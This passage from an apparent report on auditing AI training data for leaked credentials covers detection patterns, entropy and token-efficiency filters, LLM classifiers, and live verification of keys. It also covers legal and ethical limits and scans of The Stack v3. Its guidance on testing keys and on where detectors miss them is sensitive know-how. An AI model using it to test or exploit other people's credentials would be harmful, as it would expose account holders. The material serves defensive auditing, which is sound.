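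| Mailchimp | 492 | 124 | 25% |
| Azure | 377 | 73 | 19% |
| Amazon (AWS) | 1,515 | 283 | 19% |
| OpenAI | 1,037 | 181 | 17% |
| RazorPay | 1,768 | 134 | 8% |
| Alibaba | 569 | 29 | 5% |
| Cloudflare | 45,046 | 20 | 0.04% |
| GitHub | 1.9 million | 119 | 0.006% |

(The paper's text gives 0.0001% for GitHub, but the counts in its table work out at about 0.006%.)

Nearly all the matches were for GitHub, which the team attributes to the broad 40-character hexadecimal pattern. That pattern also fits session and tracking IDs, hashes embedded in pages, and the fingerprints that sites put in file names. Outside GitHub and Cloudflare, 1,609 of 7,518 matches (21%) were live. The overall live rate of 0.09% therefore mostly reflects one outdated token format and poorly describes secret scanning in general.

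The 21% is a minimum for precision, the share of matches that are correctly identified. If Mara cancels her Windle key after a crawler has copied it, the match is still correct, but Windle will reject the key. The share of live credentials is therefore roughly the precision multiplied by the share of real keys that still work. At least 42% of the Stripe matches were genuine, and the true figure could be close to 100%.

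Demir and colleagues attribute the rejected matches for Stripe, OpenAI, Amazon and SendGrid to keys that owners had already revoked or replaced. This is plausible because the formats are distinctive, but a convincing dummy key would also be rejected.

Differences in revocation can even put detectors in the wrong order when they are ranked by the share of matches that are live. The team lists Bitly among the services whose patterns match too much, yet a larger share of its matches was live than for Amazon, whose key IDs are distinctive. After the team notified the affected sites, owners revoked 55% of the Amazon credentials but only one Bitly credential and one Telegram credential. Telegram's 85% is therefore probably due partly to owners who never revoke their tokens and partly to the tokens' unusual format of a number, a colon and a key.

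### Formats that work on web text

Existing detectors for keys with a distinctive prefix and a long random part also work on a training corpus. A Stripe key, for example, looks the same in a configuration file, a forum post and a dataset record, as long as the auditor has decoded the text. If a GitHub token from 2021 or later has a checksum, an auditor can also use it to reject almost every false match offline.

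Some other formats depend on the layout of the text. Amazon's key IDs are as easy to recognise on the web as in code, but the other half of the credential must be close by in the same record. A private encryption key has unmistakable first and last lines, but the expressions that Meli and colleagues used also require line breaks between them, which an extractor may remove.

Formats with no prefix, such as GitHub's old tokens, need evidence from the surrounding text, which may be a variable name or the name of a service. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* reports that the context within a single file can rule out most false matches. This is encouraging for code datasets, which usually keep each file whole.

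Clues such as a service's name next to a 40-character string are weaker evidence on the web than in a configuration file. In Demir and colleagues' sample, 59% of the sites with exposed credentials used Cloudflare, so its name is an ordinary part of a page's code, and a detector that relies on it will flag many unrelated strings. For a bare format, an auditor who cannot test the matches should report them separately or leave the pattern out, because the few thousand matches worth checking would otherwise be lost among 1.9 million hashes and tracking IDs.

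## Entropy checks and classifiers for credentials without a fixed format

Passwords have no fixed format, and neither do API keys from services that never adopted a prefix, so a regular expression cannot distinguish them from other strings. Scanners instead test whether the string itself looks random and whether the text around it suggests a credential. The second test relies on conventions that programmers follow in code but rarely in forum posts.

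### Calculating entropy

The formula for entropy, the usual test of randomness, comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon:

H = −Σ p log2 p

p is one character's share of the string, and the sum runs over the distinct characters. In the password "sunshine", s and n each appear twice among the eight characters, so each contributes 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 bits. The other four letters appear once and contribute 1/8 × 3 = 0.375 bits each. The total is 2.5 bits per character.

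| String | Characters | Entropy |
|---|---:|---:|
| sunshine | 8 | 2.50 |
| rain is likely tomorrow | 23 | 3.61 |
| 40 random hexadecimal characters | 40 | about 3.7 on average |
| 32 random letters and digits | 32 | about 4.55 on average |
| /2026/03/18/fix-blurry-webcam-video-quickly-windows-11 | 54 | 4.59 |
| The alphabet from a to z | 26 | 4.70 |

The random key scores higher than the password and the phrase because it is longer and repeats few characters. But the formula counts characters without regard to their order, so the alphabet scores higher than the average random key.

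The original truffleHog tested the entropy of every run of more than 20 Base64 or hexadecimal characters, according to Darknet (2019), a security blog. By default, forestHog, a close copy, and detect-secrets, Yelp's open-source scanner, flag Base64 strings with entropy above 4.5 bits per character and hexadecimal strings above 3.0. The code of tartufo, a similar scanner, calculates these thresholds as 75% of the maximum entropy for each alphabet, which is 6 bits for 64 characters and 4 bits for 16.

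### Keys that are too short

A string of n characters has an entropy of at most log2 n bits per character, reached only when all its characters differ. Since 2^4.5 is about 22.6, a string needs at least 23 characters to exceed a threshold of 4.5. truffleHog therefore tested Base64 strings of 21 and 22 characters that it could never flag.

Slightly longer keys do little better. A 23-character key exceeds the 4.5-bit entropy threshold only if no character repeats, which happens in fewer than one in 100 random strings of letters and digits. At 32 characters, a common length for API keys, about 38% of random keys fall at or below the threshold.

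CredSweeper, a scanner from Samsung, avoids this by varying the entropy threshold with string length. It requires 3.9 bits at 20 characters, 4.1 at 24 and 4.4 at 32. That recovers many short random keys, but not passwords that people make up. Yelp (2018) acknowledged that its scanner would miss bad passwords, because entropy checks rely on some randomness in the string.

### Harmless strings with high entropy

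Entropy checks, like the pattern for GitHub's old tokens, cannot distinguish these tokens from commit hashes, because the tokens and hashes both average about 3.7 bits. The same applies to tracking IDs written as 32 hexadecimal characters. Images stored as Base64 text are a bigger problem, because a run of several thousand characters can score close to the maximum of 6 bits.

Web addresses can also cause false positives. tartufo counts slashes, hyphens and underscores as Base64 characters, so it tests the path in the table as a single string. The path contains only a headline and a date, but its entropy is 4.59 bits, so tartufo would flag it as a possible credential. Such paths are common throughout a crawl, and many remain in the extracted text where someone pasted a link.

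Some other text is harmless. A DNA sequence uses four letters, so its entropy cannot exceed 2 bits per character. Protein sequences use 20 letters, so their maximum is 4.32 bits, which is below the usual threshold but above the 3.5 that some scanners use. Chinese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so a whole sentence could look like one long string with few repeated characters, but tartufo skips such sentences because it checks only runs of Base64 or hexadecimal characters.

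### Token efficiency

In *Rare Not Random*, Rice, the developer of Gitleaks, proposes measuring how rare a string is instead of how random it looks. His method uses the kind of tokeniser that prepares text for language models. The tokeniser builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most common pairs of characters in a large body of text, so common words become single tokens, while an unfamiliar string breaks into many short ones.

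Token efficiency is the number of characters divided by the number of tokens. "Password" is one token, so its efficiency is 8. A random 24-character key in Rice's example splits into 22 tokens, for an efficiency of 1.1. The filter keeps strings with an efficiency below 2.5 as possible credentials.

Rice compared the two measures on CredData, a collection of labelled strings from real repositories. Token efficiency kept 98.6% of the real credentials (its recall), and 57.3% of the strings it kept were real credentials (its precision). Entropy with a threshold of 3.5 had a recall of 70.4% and a precision of 21.1%. Adding a filter for ordinary words raised precision to 80.4% for token efficiency and 76.6% for entropy, but entropy still missed about a third of the credentials. Help Net Security's *Betterleaks* calls the token efficiency filter the most significant technical change in Betterleaks,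 Rice's successor to Gitleaks.

The comparison probably overstates the new measure's advantage somewhat, because Rice chose the cutoff of 2.5 after looking at the same data, but the gap in recall is too wide for that to explain all of it. Like entropy, the new measure cannot distinguish a hash from a token, because one is as rare as the other. Rice also warns that weak passwords such as "password123" go undetected because they look like natural language.

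In web text, a long Finnish or Turkish word might also look like a key, because a tokeniser trained mostly on English tends to split words from other languages into short pieces. CredData comes from code repositories, so it cannot show how often this would happen.

### Filters that depend on code

Since many harmless strings look random, scanners also check the context. GitGuardian's *Generic high entropy secret* documents one such detector. It accepts strings with as little as 3 bits of entropy, but they must be at least 16 characters long and contain two digits. The string must also be assigned, with a sign such as `=` or `:`, to a variable whose name contains "secret", "token", "credential", "auth" or a form of "api_key".

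Suppose Mara also uses a map service whose keys are 32 random letters and digits. The detector finds the key in her script, where the line starts with `map_api_key =`. It misses the same key when she writes "my api key is" on a forum and pastes the string, because "is" is not an assignment sign and the pattern for "api_key" doesn't allow a space. GitGuardian's list of strings the detector won't catch includes a key that follows a line of text.

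The filters against false matches can also discard real credentials in prose. GitGuardian discards a match if strings such as "test", "hash" or "sha" occur within 30 characters of it. In code, these strings usually mark a dummy value or a checksum. But the published patterns have no word boundaries, so "test" also matches "latest" and "sha" matches "share". If Mara wrote "here's my latest token:" before a real key, the filter would discard the key.

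File names are another clue that web text lacks. Scanners use them to skip files known to be full of hashes, such as lock files, which record the exact version of each package a program uses. A web page's address seldom indicates its contents so precisely. In code, developers can also add a special comment that tells *detect-secrets* to ignore a harmless line.

Lists of placeholders carry over to prose best because they apply to the string itself, and "YOUR_API_KEY" is a dummy wherever it appears. Tutorials are full of such strings, but many tutorial writers prefer a made-up key that looks real and explain in the next sentence that it is fake. A filter that checks only the string cannot use that explanation.

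Ahmed, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs*, measured how such filters perform outside source code, using GitHub issues, where users describe bugs in a mix of prose, logs and code. They ran 761 regular expressions on the text and labelled 54,148 matches by hand. About 5,900 were real credentials.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
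| Regular expressions alone | 6.8% | 100% |
| With entropy | 11.2% | 97.5% |
| With entropy, keywords and other rules | 13.0% | 68.7% |

Recall starts at 100% because the team counted only credentials that the expressions had found. The 6.8% is hard to reconcile with the test set, where 10.9% of the strings were real. The keywords and rules raised precision by less than two points but lost more than a quarter of the credentials. Issues still contain a lot of code, so the result on ordinary web pages could well be worse.

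### Paste sites

Security teams met a similar problem on paste sites such as Pastebin, where people can publish plain text anonymously. Attackers often post stolen logins there, with no variable names or file types to guide a scanner. Monitoring programs can instead apply rules to the whole document. For example, a program can count the lines that consist of an email address, a separator and a short string, and flag the page when the count passes a limit.

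A single line of that form might be an example from a manual, but a page with 500 of them is almost certainly a dump of stolen accounts, even if every password is a word like "sunshine" that no entropy test would flag.

This approach suits a training corpus because it works on text that contains no code. It relies on line breaks, which some processing steps remove, and it has to exclude mailing lists and server logs, which also repeat email addresses. It does not help find a single password in a forum thread.

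### Language models as classifiers

A language model can use the text around a key, such as a sentence saying it is fake, to judge whether the key is real. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) tested this on SecretBench, a labelled dataset from 818 GitHub repositories. It contains 97,479 strings flagged by regular expressions, of which 15,084 are real credentials. The model classified each string as a credential or not, using a 200-character window of surrounding code.

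The team scored the models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. The test set had 1,500 real credentials and 1,500 other strings.

| Model | Preparation | F1 |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-4o | Instructions only | 84.3% |
| GPT-4o | Several examples in the prompt | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Several examples in the prompt | 88.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Several examples in the prompt | 79.1% |
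| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Further training on 24,000 labelled strings | 98.5% |

The small LLaMA model, which runs on a single graphics card, outperformed the much larger models after the team trained it for the task. It missed 37 of the 1,500 credentials and raised four false alarms.

Those four false alarms matter more on the web, where real credentials are much rarer. If the LLaMA model made errors at the same rate on Demir and colleagues' 1.9 million GitHub matches, it would keep about 116 of the 119 live tokens, along with some 5,000 false alarms. The list would be far shorter, but about 98% of it would still not be live tokens. This estimate is rough because four errors are too few to estimate the error rate precisely.

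SecretBench also contains only 150 real passwords, the credentials that entropy handles worst, compared with 5,791 real private keys. Some of its labels are debatable. Several of the model's 37 misses were public keys, which SecretBench labels as sensitive but the model was instructed to treat as harmless.

Ahmed and colleagues repeated the experiment on their GitHub issues. GPT-4o with examples reached an F1 of 80.1%. CodeBERT, a much smaller model trained on code, reached 92.7% after further training, and the best of the larger open models, Qwen-7B, reached 94.5%. Qwen-7B wrongly flagged 46 of 7,235 harmless strings and missed 52 of 888 credentials. *IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that uses the CodeBERT version to warn people while they type an issue.

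These are the most encouraging results for web text, since the rules that failed on issues were applied to the same strings. The models also needed little context, as widening the window from 200 to 300 characters improved CodeBERT's F1 by only 0.1 points. An auditor therefore needs to keep only a short excerpt around each match. But when the team applied its method to 178 other repositories, F1 fell to 81.6%. The annotators also judged every string by eye, without testing whether it worked, so a convincing fake may be labeled as a real credential in both the training and the test data.

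Other recent classifiers have similarly high reported scores on code. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) gives a precision of 99.8% for a classifier built on the older models BERT and GPT-2. In *Argus*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o access to the rest of the repository. They had first checked 2,000 TruffleHog matches by hand and found that fewer than 3.4% were genuine leaks.

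Argus checks a match in three stages. It checks the string for placeholders or a wrong format, then the surrounding text for signs that the string is only an example, and finally which other files use the credential. For instance, if a payment program loads a private key, the key is probably in real use. On 97 test cases, Argus had 96.4% precision and 94.6% recall.

Most of the improvement came from the third stage, which raised the share of cases Argus classified correctly from 77% to 95%. The test had only 97 cases, but it suggests that audits of web text will be less accurate, because a web page has no other files to consult. An auditor could use the third stage on a code dataset by regrouping the files by repository.

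### A placeholder filter on chat logs

*WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) looked for keys in text that is closer to forum posts. It searched the 82,843 conversations that contain code in WildChat, a public dataset of conversations with ChatGPT. Regular expressions for names such as "CLIENT_SECRET" matched in 1,380 of them, but many of the matches were placeholders that ChatGPT had inserted for the user to fill in.

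To remove these, the team trained a small classifier on 100,000 artificial strings, half of them realistic keys and half placeholders. The classifier used 43 measurements of each string, and the most informative were the share of digits and the entropy. It correctly classified 99.7% of artificial strings outside its training set.

On the real conversations, it reduced the 1,380 to 209. The researchers read these and found real keys in 111, or 53%. The user had supplied the key in 84 of the 111 conversations, but these contained only 34 different keys because some people pasted the same prompt repeatedly. Some keys still worked, so the researchers did not publish them.

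The drop from 99.7% to 53% suggests that artificial placeholders are much easier to recognise than those that occur in practice, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because one counts strings and the other conversations. The researchers report no check of the 1,171 conversations the classifier rejected, so the number of real keys among them is unknown.

### The cost of classifying a whole corpus

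All these classifiers read only strings that a less compute-intensive detector has already flagged. Running them on every document would find more, but would take too much compute for a large corpus. Rahman and colleagues needed 0.1924 seconds per match on one RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card, and the web part of Dolma 3 has 9.7 billion documents after deduplication.

| What the classifier reads | Number of excerpts | Time on one card |
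|---|---:|---:|
| One excerpt from every document | 9.7 billion | 59 years |
| Matches from a generic entropy detector | 69 million | 155 days |
| Matches for known formats | 420,000 | 23 hours |

The second row applies the per-commit match rate of GitGuardian's generic detector, about 7,150 matches per million commits, to web pages. The third uses the rate of one file in 23,000 from Meli and colleagues' snapshot of GitHub. Both rates come from code, so they could be far off for web pages.

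The first row is too low because one 200-character excerpt covers a fraction of most pages. If the average document had 4,000 characters, reading every document in full, 200 characters at a time, would take nearly 1,200 years. Processing many excerpts at once would reduce the time in every row, but the ratios between rows would stay about the same.

Commercial models are expensive at this scale. Wang and colleagues paid $2.21 for their 97 cases, or about 2.3 cents each. At that price, checking the 69 million generic matches would cost $1.6 million, and one call per document would cost $221 million. Rice's program computes token efficiency in about 12 microseconds per string, so it could filter all 69 million matches in under 15 minutes before any model reads them.

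Running the classifier only on detector matches saves work but lowers recall. If someone writes on a forum that her password is her dog's name followed by 2019, a model that read the whole post could recognize the risk. No detector would flag the sentence, so the classifier would never receive it.

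## Testing matches against live services

A classifier can only detect whether a string looks like a real credential, so verification sends a harmless test request to the issuing service to check whether the credential works. A live result is the strongest evidence a scan can produce, but a count of live credentials omits many real ones and includes some that their owners meant to publish.

### A request that changes nothing

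For Amazon keys, Demir and colleagues used a request named GetCallerIdentity, which identifies the key's owner. The scanner uses the secret half of the credential to compute a signature, then sends the signature and the key ID without sending the secret itself. Amazon repeats the calculation with its own copy of the secret, and if the two signatures match, it returns the account number and the user's name. The request needs no permissions, so it succeeds even for a key that has none.

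Some companies have built a request specifically for checking whether a credential works. In *How TruffleHog Verifies Secrets*, Leon praises the networking company Tailscale for one that returns very little data. For other services, TruffleHog's developers have to pick an ordinary request, such as one for the account's profile. GitHub chooses the least intrusive request and avoids any that returns personal information, according to its *About validity checks*.

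Testing a key can retrieve personal data, depending on the request. To test Stripe keys, Demir and colleagues requested the account's payments, a list that can include customers' names. They read only the status code, which shows whether a request succeeded, but Stripe's servers would still have sent the list. According to GitLab's *Validity checks*, GitLab requests only the account's balance.

A test can also use up the key owner's request quota. Each test of a key for Beamer, a service for product announcements, counts against a monthly limit, which is 1,000 requests on free plans. An auditor should therefore merge repeated matches before testing, so that each key is tested only once. The walkability key, for example, appeared 57,029 times in the December 2024 crawl.

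### Recording the result

Suppose a scanner tests Mara's key and Windle rejects it. Mara may have cancelled the key, but Windle may also have rejected it for another reason, so a scan that records every rejected key as "dead" will undercount live keys.

| Response | Possible causes | Record as |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The key works | Live |
| Refused | The owner revoked it, nobody ever issued it, or it belongs to another server | Rejected |
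| Too many requests | The key's account or the tester has reached a limit | Live or undetermined, depending on the service |
| Blocked | The service or the owner bars the tester's address | Undetermined |
| Server error or no response | A fault on either side | Undetermined, then retry |

The status code alone does not always show whether a key is valid. Leon notes that Zenscrape sends "too many requests" only when a valid account has reached its limit, so that response confirms the key. Braintree, a payment company, returns a success code for almost every request and puts the real result in the body of the response.

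Many of TruffleHog's detectors once accepted any status code in the success range. In a review of the OpenAI detector, the contributor rgmz (2024) argued for accepting only the codes that a service documents. With this rule, if the service changes its system, the scanner reports an error instead of wrongly reporting a key as live.

GitGuardian's *Validity checks* describes five labels: valid, invalid, failed to check, cannot check and unknown. When GitGuardian's tools check new code, they ignore only keys with a confirmed "invalid" result. A label can still be wrong. GitLab may record a live key for the email service Mailgun as inactive if the customer accepts requests only from approved IP addresses. It records a key for Brevo, another email service, as possibly active under the same restriction.

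Demir and colleagues retested their keys every day. On the first day, they counted 1,405 exposures on websites, but only 1,175 still passed verification. They think this was probably because Alibaba, RazorPay and Twilio had blocked their address. If they had recorded the blocks as rejected keys, they could have reported up to 230 revocations that never happened.

### What a live count leaves out

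A count of live credentials excludes those that their owners revoked before the test and any types that the scanner cannot test or the auditor decides not to. Demir and colleagues found 557 types of credential in their data and tested 14, so they call their count of 1,748 live credentials a lower bound. The untested types may well include more live credentials than the tested ones.

Passwords often can't be tested without knowing which system they unlock, and the text may not include that information. For example, a forum post may contain a database password but not the server's address. Tokens for software that companies host themselves cause a similar problem. If HashiCorp's public service rejects a token, GitLab records it as possibly active, because a private installation might still accept it.

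A private encryption key doesn't identify the machines that use it, but researchers can find some of them without logging in. Anyone who has a private key can compute the matching public key, and servers send their public keys to anyone who connects. In *Secrets Revealed in Container Images*, Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues (2023) found 52,107 private keys in Docker images, which are packaged programs that people share online. They then searched the internet and found 275,269 servers that used these keys to prove their identity.

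This method misses private keys that people use to log in, because most servers don't publish a list of the user keys they accept. An auditor could find the key to a company's main server in a corpus and not know what it opens.

### The effect of time

The text of a corpus is fixed on the day of the crawl, but the test may come years later. Each time an owner revokes a key in between, the live count falls. The count therefore measures the danger to account holders on the day of the test, and it excludes revoked keys that remain in the training data.

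It is hard to estimate from a later test how many keys worked on the day of the crawl, because the known survival rates disagree. In Truffle Security's scan of GitLab and Bitbucket, 80.9% of the keys still worked after six months. If keys kept failing at that rate, only 18% would still work after four years, yet GitGuardian found that 64% of its 2022 credentials were still valid in 2026. Differences between the samples may explain part of the gap. Attentive owners also probably revoke their keys early, while the rest never do.

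The largest retest so far covers only Amazon keys. On 10 August 2026, Truffle Security retested 10,616 pairs that its scanners had found in public sources over the previous four years, and 88% still worked. All of them had passed verification when the company first found them, so the 88% is the share of live keys that stayed live and can't be applied to untested matches. Only 19% of the Amazon matches that Demir and colleagues tested were live.

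The sample was not random either. Truffle Security had verified 64,024 pairs but retested only the 10,616 for which it had "complete credentials", and it did not explain why it lacked the others. If it had kept credentials for a larger share of its recent finds than of its older ones, the result would overstate how many older keys still work, because a key found in July 2026 had only a few weeks to be revoked before the retest.

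Even with these reservations, the retest shows that old text can still contain working keys. Truffle Security could read the creation dates of 2,903 of the live keys. Half were more than five years old, and the oldest was 17.4 years old. Dolma 3 draws on 104 releases of Common Crawl, so a single test of that corpus would include keys whose owners have had anywhere from months to many years to revoke them.

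### Google keys that gained access to Gemini

A key can also become more dangerous without any change to the text. For more than a decade, Google told developers that some of its API keys were safe to publish. In its Maps documentation, it told them to put the key directly into a page's HTML. PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* quotes a security checklist for Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, as saying that Firebase API keys "are not secret". These keys identified the project making a request but did not protect any private data.

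Google later let the same keys access Gemini, its AI model. Leon explains the resulting problem in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*. A developer publishes a Maps key on a website, and years later a colleague turns on Gemini for the same project. Every unrestricted key in the project, including the one on the website, can now use Gemini, and Google warns nobody. New keys were unrestricted by default. Anyone who copied the key from the page could read files that the owner had uploaded to Gemini, exhaust the owner's quota or run up a bill.

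Leon's team searched the November 2025 Common Crawl and found 2,863 live Google API keys that could access Gemini. Willison (2026) notes in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that the team tested the keys by requesting Gemini's list of models, which doesn't access the owner's files. The owners included banks, security companies, recruitment firms and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been on a public Google page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

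The team reported the problem on 21 November 2025. Google replied four days later that the behaviour was intended. It reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December, after seeing examples from its own websites. By 12 December, it was restricting the exposed keys. The findings became public in February 2026.

Some owners were still losing money months later. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), the owner of a small Brazilian tyre shop describes more than 600,000 Gemini requests made with a Maps key from 2021. The shop's credit card was charged $7,500 within an hour on 10 June, and another $6,500 was pending. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) reports that Gemini began rejecting unrestricted keys on 19 June and Google planned to reject all keys of the old type by September.

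An auditor's conclusions about a crawl from early 2023 would therefore have depended on when they tested it. An unrestricted Maps key in the crawl was harmless at first. Once someone turned on Gemini, the key could expose private files, but since June 2026 it no longer can. Such keys are also a danger mostly in the raw crawl, because Google's sample code puts the key inside a script tag, which text extractors remove.

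### Live keys that are meant to be public

A live key is not necessarily a leaked secret, an objection Demir and colleagues raise to Truffle Security's scan of the December 2024 crawl. Stripe, for example, issues "publishable" keys for use in web pages, and GitLab tests these along with the confidential ones. An "active" result for a publishable key shows only that the key works, which is not evidence of a leak.

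When Demir's team contacted site owners, five said their key was safe to publish and four said it was read-only. One company had deliberately published an Amazon key that could only add records to a single data stream. It accepted the risk of junk data because a more secure design would have cost more.

But when the team asked further questions, several owners turned out to have keys with much wider permissions than they realized. The developer of firmware for radio transmitters first replied that the exposed GitHub token could only read public repositories, then checked and found that it had full access.

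Live keys vary in how much damage they could do, which a simple count does not measure. In Truffle Security's retest, 9,308 keys still worked, and 768 of them gave full control of a company's Amazon account. Amazon had already detected 929 keys as exposed and restricted what they could do, though they still passed verification. The median account had spent three cents in the previous month.

### The law on using someone else's key

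A tester has to make more requests with a key to find out what it can do, and the account belongs to someone else. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In 2022, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers researchers who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to make such systems or their users safer.

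Testing a key to warn its owner seems to fit this definition, but testing thousands of keys only to publish a total fits less well. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing. Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed researchers in the US and the UK for *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*. The interviewees mentioned contract law more often than any other legal risk, because research often breaks a service's terms of use. They also worried that many of their protections rest on informal decisions or non-binding guidance.

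In the EU, Article 3 of the 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish intentional access "without right" when someone gains it by infringing a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. A tester could argue that one request for an account name is minor, or that a published key no longer secures anything.

A German case makes the second argument look weak. A self-employed programmer found a database password stored in plain text in software from the company Modern Solution and used it to log in. Scherschel's *Modern Solution* reports that his conviction under Germany's hacking law is final. The Federal Constitutional Court then declined to hear his complaint and gave no reasons, according to Scherschel's *Federal Constitutional Court rejects appeal in Modern Solution case*. The case doesn't settle whether verification is legal, because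 logging in to a database of customers' data goes further than asking for an account name. But it suggests that a password can count as a security measure even if anyone with the software can read it.

### The ethical dispute

Researchers disagree about whether to test matches. In *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable*, Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) compare three studies that searched the source files of papers on the preprint server arXiv for sensitive material. As far as they can tell, none tested a credential. They argue that using private access data without consent usually violates research norms, and that a test may set off alarms that distress the owner. *The Silent Spill* (2026), a study of sensitive data in public web addresses, also did not use the API keys it found.

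The alarms that testing sets off are a real drawback, because the owner can't see the tester's intentions. CyberWire's *Research Saturday 4.6.24* (2024) describes an experiment in which a researcher planted decoy Amazon keys on a small website. Someone eventually tested them through a VPN, which hides the user's address, and the researcher could not tell whether it was an attacker or a colleague.

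The argument for testing is that untested matches waste people's time. Fewer than one in 1,000 of Demir and colleagues' matches were live, so without testing they would have had to send a huge number of false warnings or none. Leon and Ayrey's *Bug Bounty Hunting Leaked Credentials* describes a similar dilemma at HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay people who report security flaws. Some customers tried to penalise researchers for testing a key, while others rejected reports because nobody had shown that the key worked. HackerOne now allows researchers to log in and immediately log out, without using any of the account's functions.

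Few large studies stop there. Demir and colleagues report that their 119 GitHub tokens gave access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. Counting these presumably required further requests with the tokens, although they write that they never used a credential to access privileged information. In its retest, Truffle Security read the permissions, budgets, spending and registered contact details of accounts. All of these checks were read-only and they produced the best evidence of which keys are dangerous, but HackerOne's rule would not have allowed them.

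How much an auditor loses by not testing matches against live services depends on the credential's format. Pennekamp and colleagues, who conducted one of the three arXiv studies, used only offline checks, such as recalculating a checksum. This works well for GitHub's newer tokens, but an offline list of matches is almost useless for the old format, which has no checksum.

### Asking the issuer

The service that issued a key can check whether it is still valid without anyone logging in, because it has a record of the keys it issued. According to GitLab's *Secret Detection Validity Checks*, GitLab looks up its own tokens in its database and contacts other companies only about keys they issued.

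Outsiders can send their matches to the issuer, which can then revoke the key or contact its customer. GitHub does this with matches it finds in the public code it hosts, and Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* describes a tool that extends this to the whole web. Reporting a match to the issuer avoids most of the legal risk because the researcher never uses the account.

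If Windle keeps a hash of every key it has issued, the researcher could hash each match and send only the hash instead of the key. Windle would recognise its own keys and learn nothing useful about the others, since nobody can recover a long random string from its hash. Passwords are less safe to send this way, because anyone can hash a list of common passwords and compare the results.

If an issuer such as Windle records when it created and cancelled each key, it can also tell an auditor how many keys worked on the day of the crawl, which no later test can show. However, an auditor would need a separate arrangement with each issuer. For many small services, the auditor's only options are still to test the keys directly or leave them untested.

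### Why personal data has no equivalent test

No service issues home addresses or medical histories, so none can confirm them. An auditor could check whether an email address or phone number is in use, but learning whose it is would usually mean contacting the person, which is itself an intrusion.

A program can check some numbers offline. The last digit of a payment card number, for example, is computed from the others, so the program can reject nine out of ten random strings of digits. A string that passes may still be invented, and the only direct test would be to try the card.

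Even a perfect test would not show whether the text is harmless. The copies of Mara's key in every corpus are useless to a thief if Windle rejects it, but even if her phone number no longer works, the text around it may still reveal her name, her town and that she was ill that year.

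## Scans of code datasets and of a whole dataset host

Secret scanning should work best on training data that is source code, because developers built the detectors for such files. The largest test so far is in Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026). The company scanned the full edition of The Stack v3, a copy of 224.6 million public GitHub repositories that Hugging Face finished collecting on 7 August 2025.

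On 27 and 28 July 2026, the company tested the matches with the issuing services, which accepted 543,699 different credentials. These appeared in 1,103,438 places, an average of about two each. The three largest groups were 69,041 keys for Google Cloud service accounts (accounts used by programs rather than people), 51,067 connection strings for MongoDB databases and 33,343 Google API keys.

Most of the method works on this dataset as it does on GitHub. The dataset keeps each file whole and records its path and repository, so detectors can still use variable names, file types and code layout. A scanner can also test the passwords in connection strings, because each string contains the database's address, user name and password.

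The count applies only to the full edition. Nobody seems to have published a scan of the redacted training edition.

### What the snapshot leaves out

The biggest loss is the commit history. Linuxiac's *Over Half a Million Credentials Leaked on GitHub Remain Active* (2026) notes that without it, the scan could not find credentials in deleted commits or other branches.

Many of those credentials probably still work. In Truffle Security's earlier scan of GitLab and Bitbucket, most developers who tried to fix a leak used methods that left the credential valid, such as overwriting the file. The figure of 543,699 is therefore an undercount of unknown size.

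The crawler and filters also left out forks with fewer than five stars, files over 5 MB, and files whose licences restrict reuse. The dataset lists 43.9 billion files, but Hugging Face supplies no text for 28.3 billion of them. Nearly half of those are binary files, oversized files and the like. The other 14.8 billion are readable text in formats that the language detector did not recognise, and a private key saved in its own file could easily be among them.

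The missing text also makes the density of live credentials hard to determine. Truffle Security counts 58.5 billion files, a third more than Hugging Face lists. That count gives 9.3 live credentials per million files, but the density is about 35 per million if only the 15.6 billion files with text could produce a match.

### How old the leaks are

Without the commit history, Truffle Security could not look up when each credential was introduced. It used the date the file last changed instead, taking the earliest date if a credential had several copies. By this measure, the median age was 784 days, and 10% of the credentials were more than 6.3 years old. The oldest, at 16.1 years, was a database login in a web server's configuration file from June 2009.

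The company writes that it counted up to the day of the test, but its figures fit a count up to the end of the crawl. The crawl ended 16.1 years after June 2009. If the median age had been 784 days on the day of the test, about half of the credentials would date from after early June 2024, but 63% date from before March 2024. The test came almost a year after the crawl ended, so the median credential was then about 1,138 days old, or just over three years.

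The leaks are probably even older than reported. Truffle Security acknowledges that any later edit to a file makes the leak look newer. Edits to other files in the repository may have the same effect, because the crawler downloaded each repository as a single archive, and Git normally stamps every file in such an archive with the date of the latest commit. If Hugging Face took its dates from these timestamps, a key leaked in 2019 would count as a 2025 leak after someone corrected a typo in a different file that year.

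### GitHub's alerts and push protection

Truffle Security used these dates to judge GitHub's defences. Alerts notify a repository's owner about a credential that is already public. GitHub made them free for all public repositories on 28 February 2023. Push protection scans a change while the developer uploads it and blocks the upload if it recognises a credential, although the developer can override the block. GitHub offered push protection to all public repositories in May 2023 and turned it on by default on 29 February 2024.

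Of the live credentials, 245,959 (45%) date from before the free alerts, 97,897 (18%) from the following year, and 199,843 (37%) from after push protection became the default. The last number is too high if later commits gave old leaks a date after that change, but nobody can tell by how much without the commit history.

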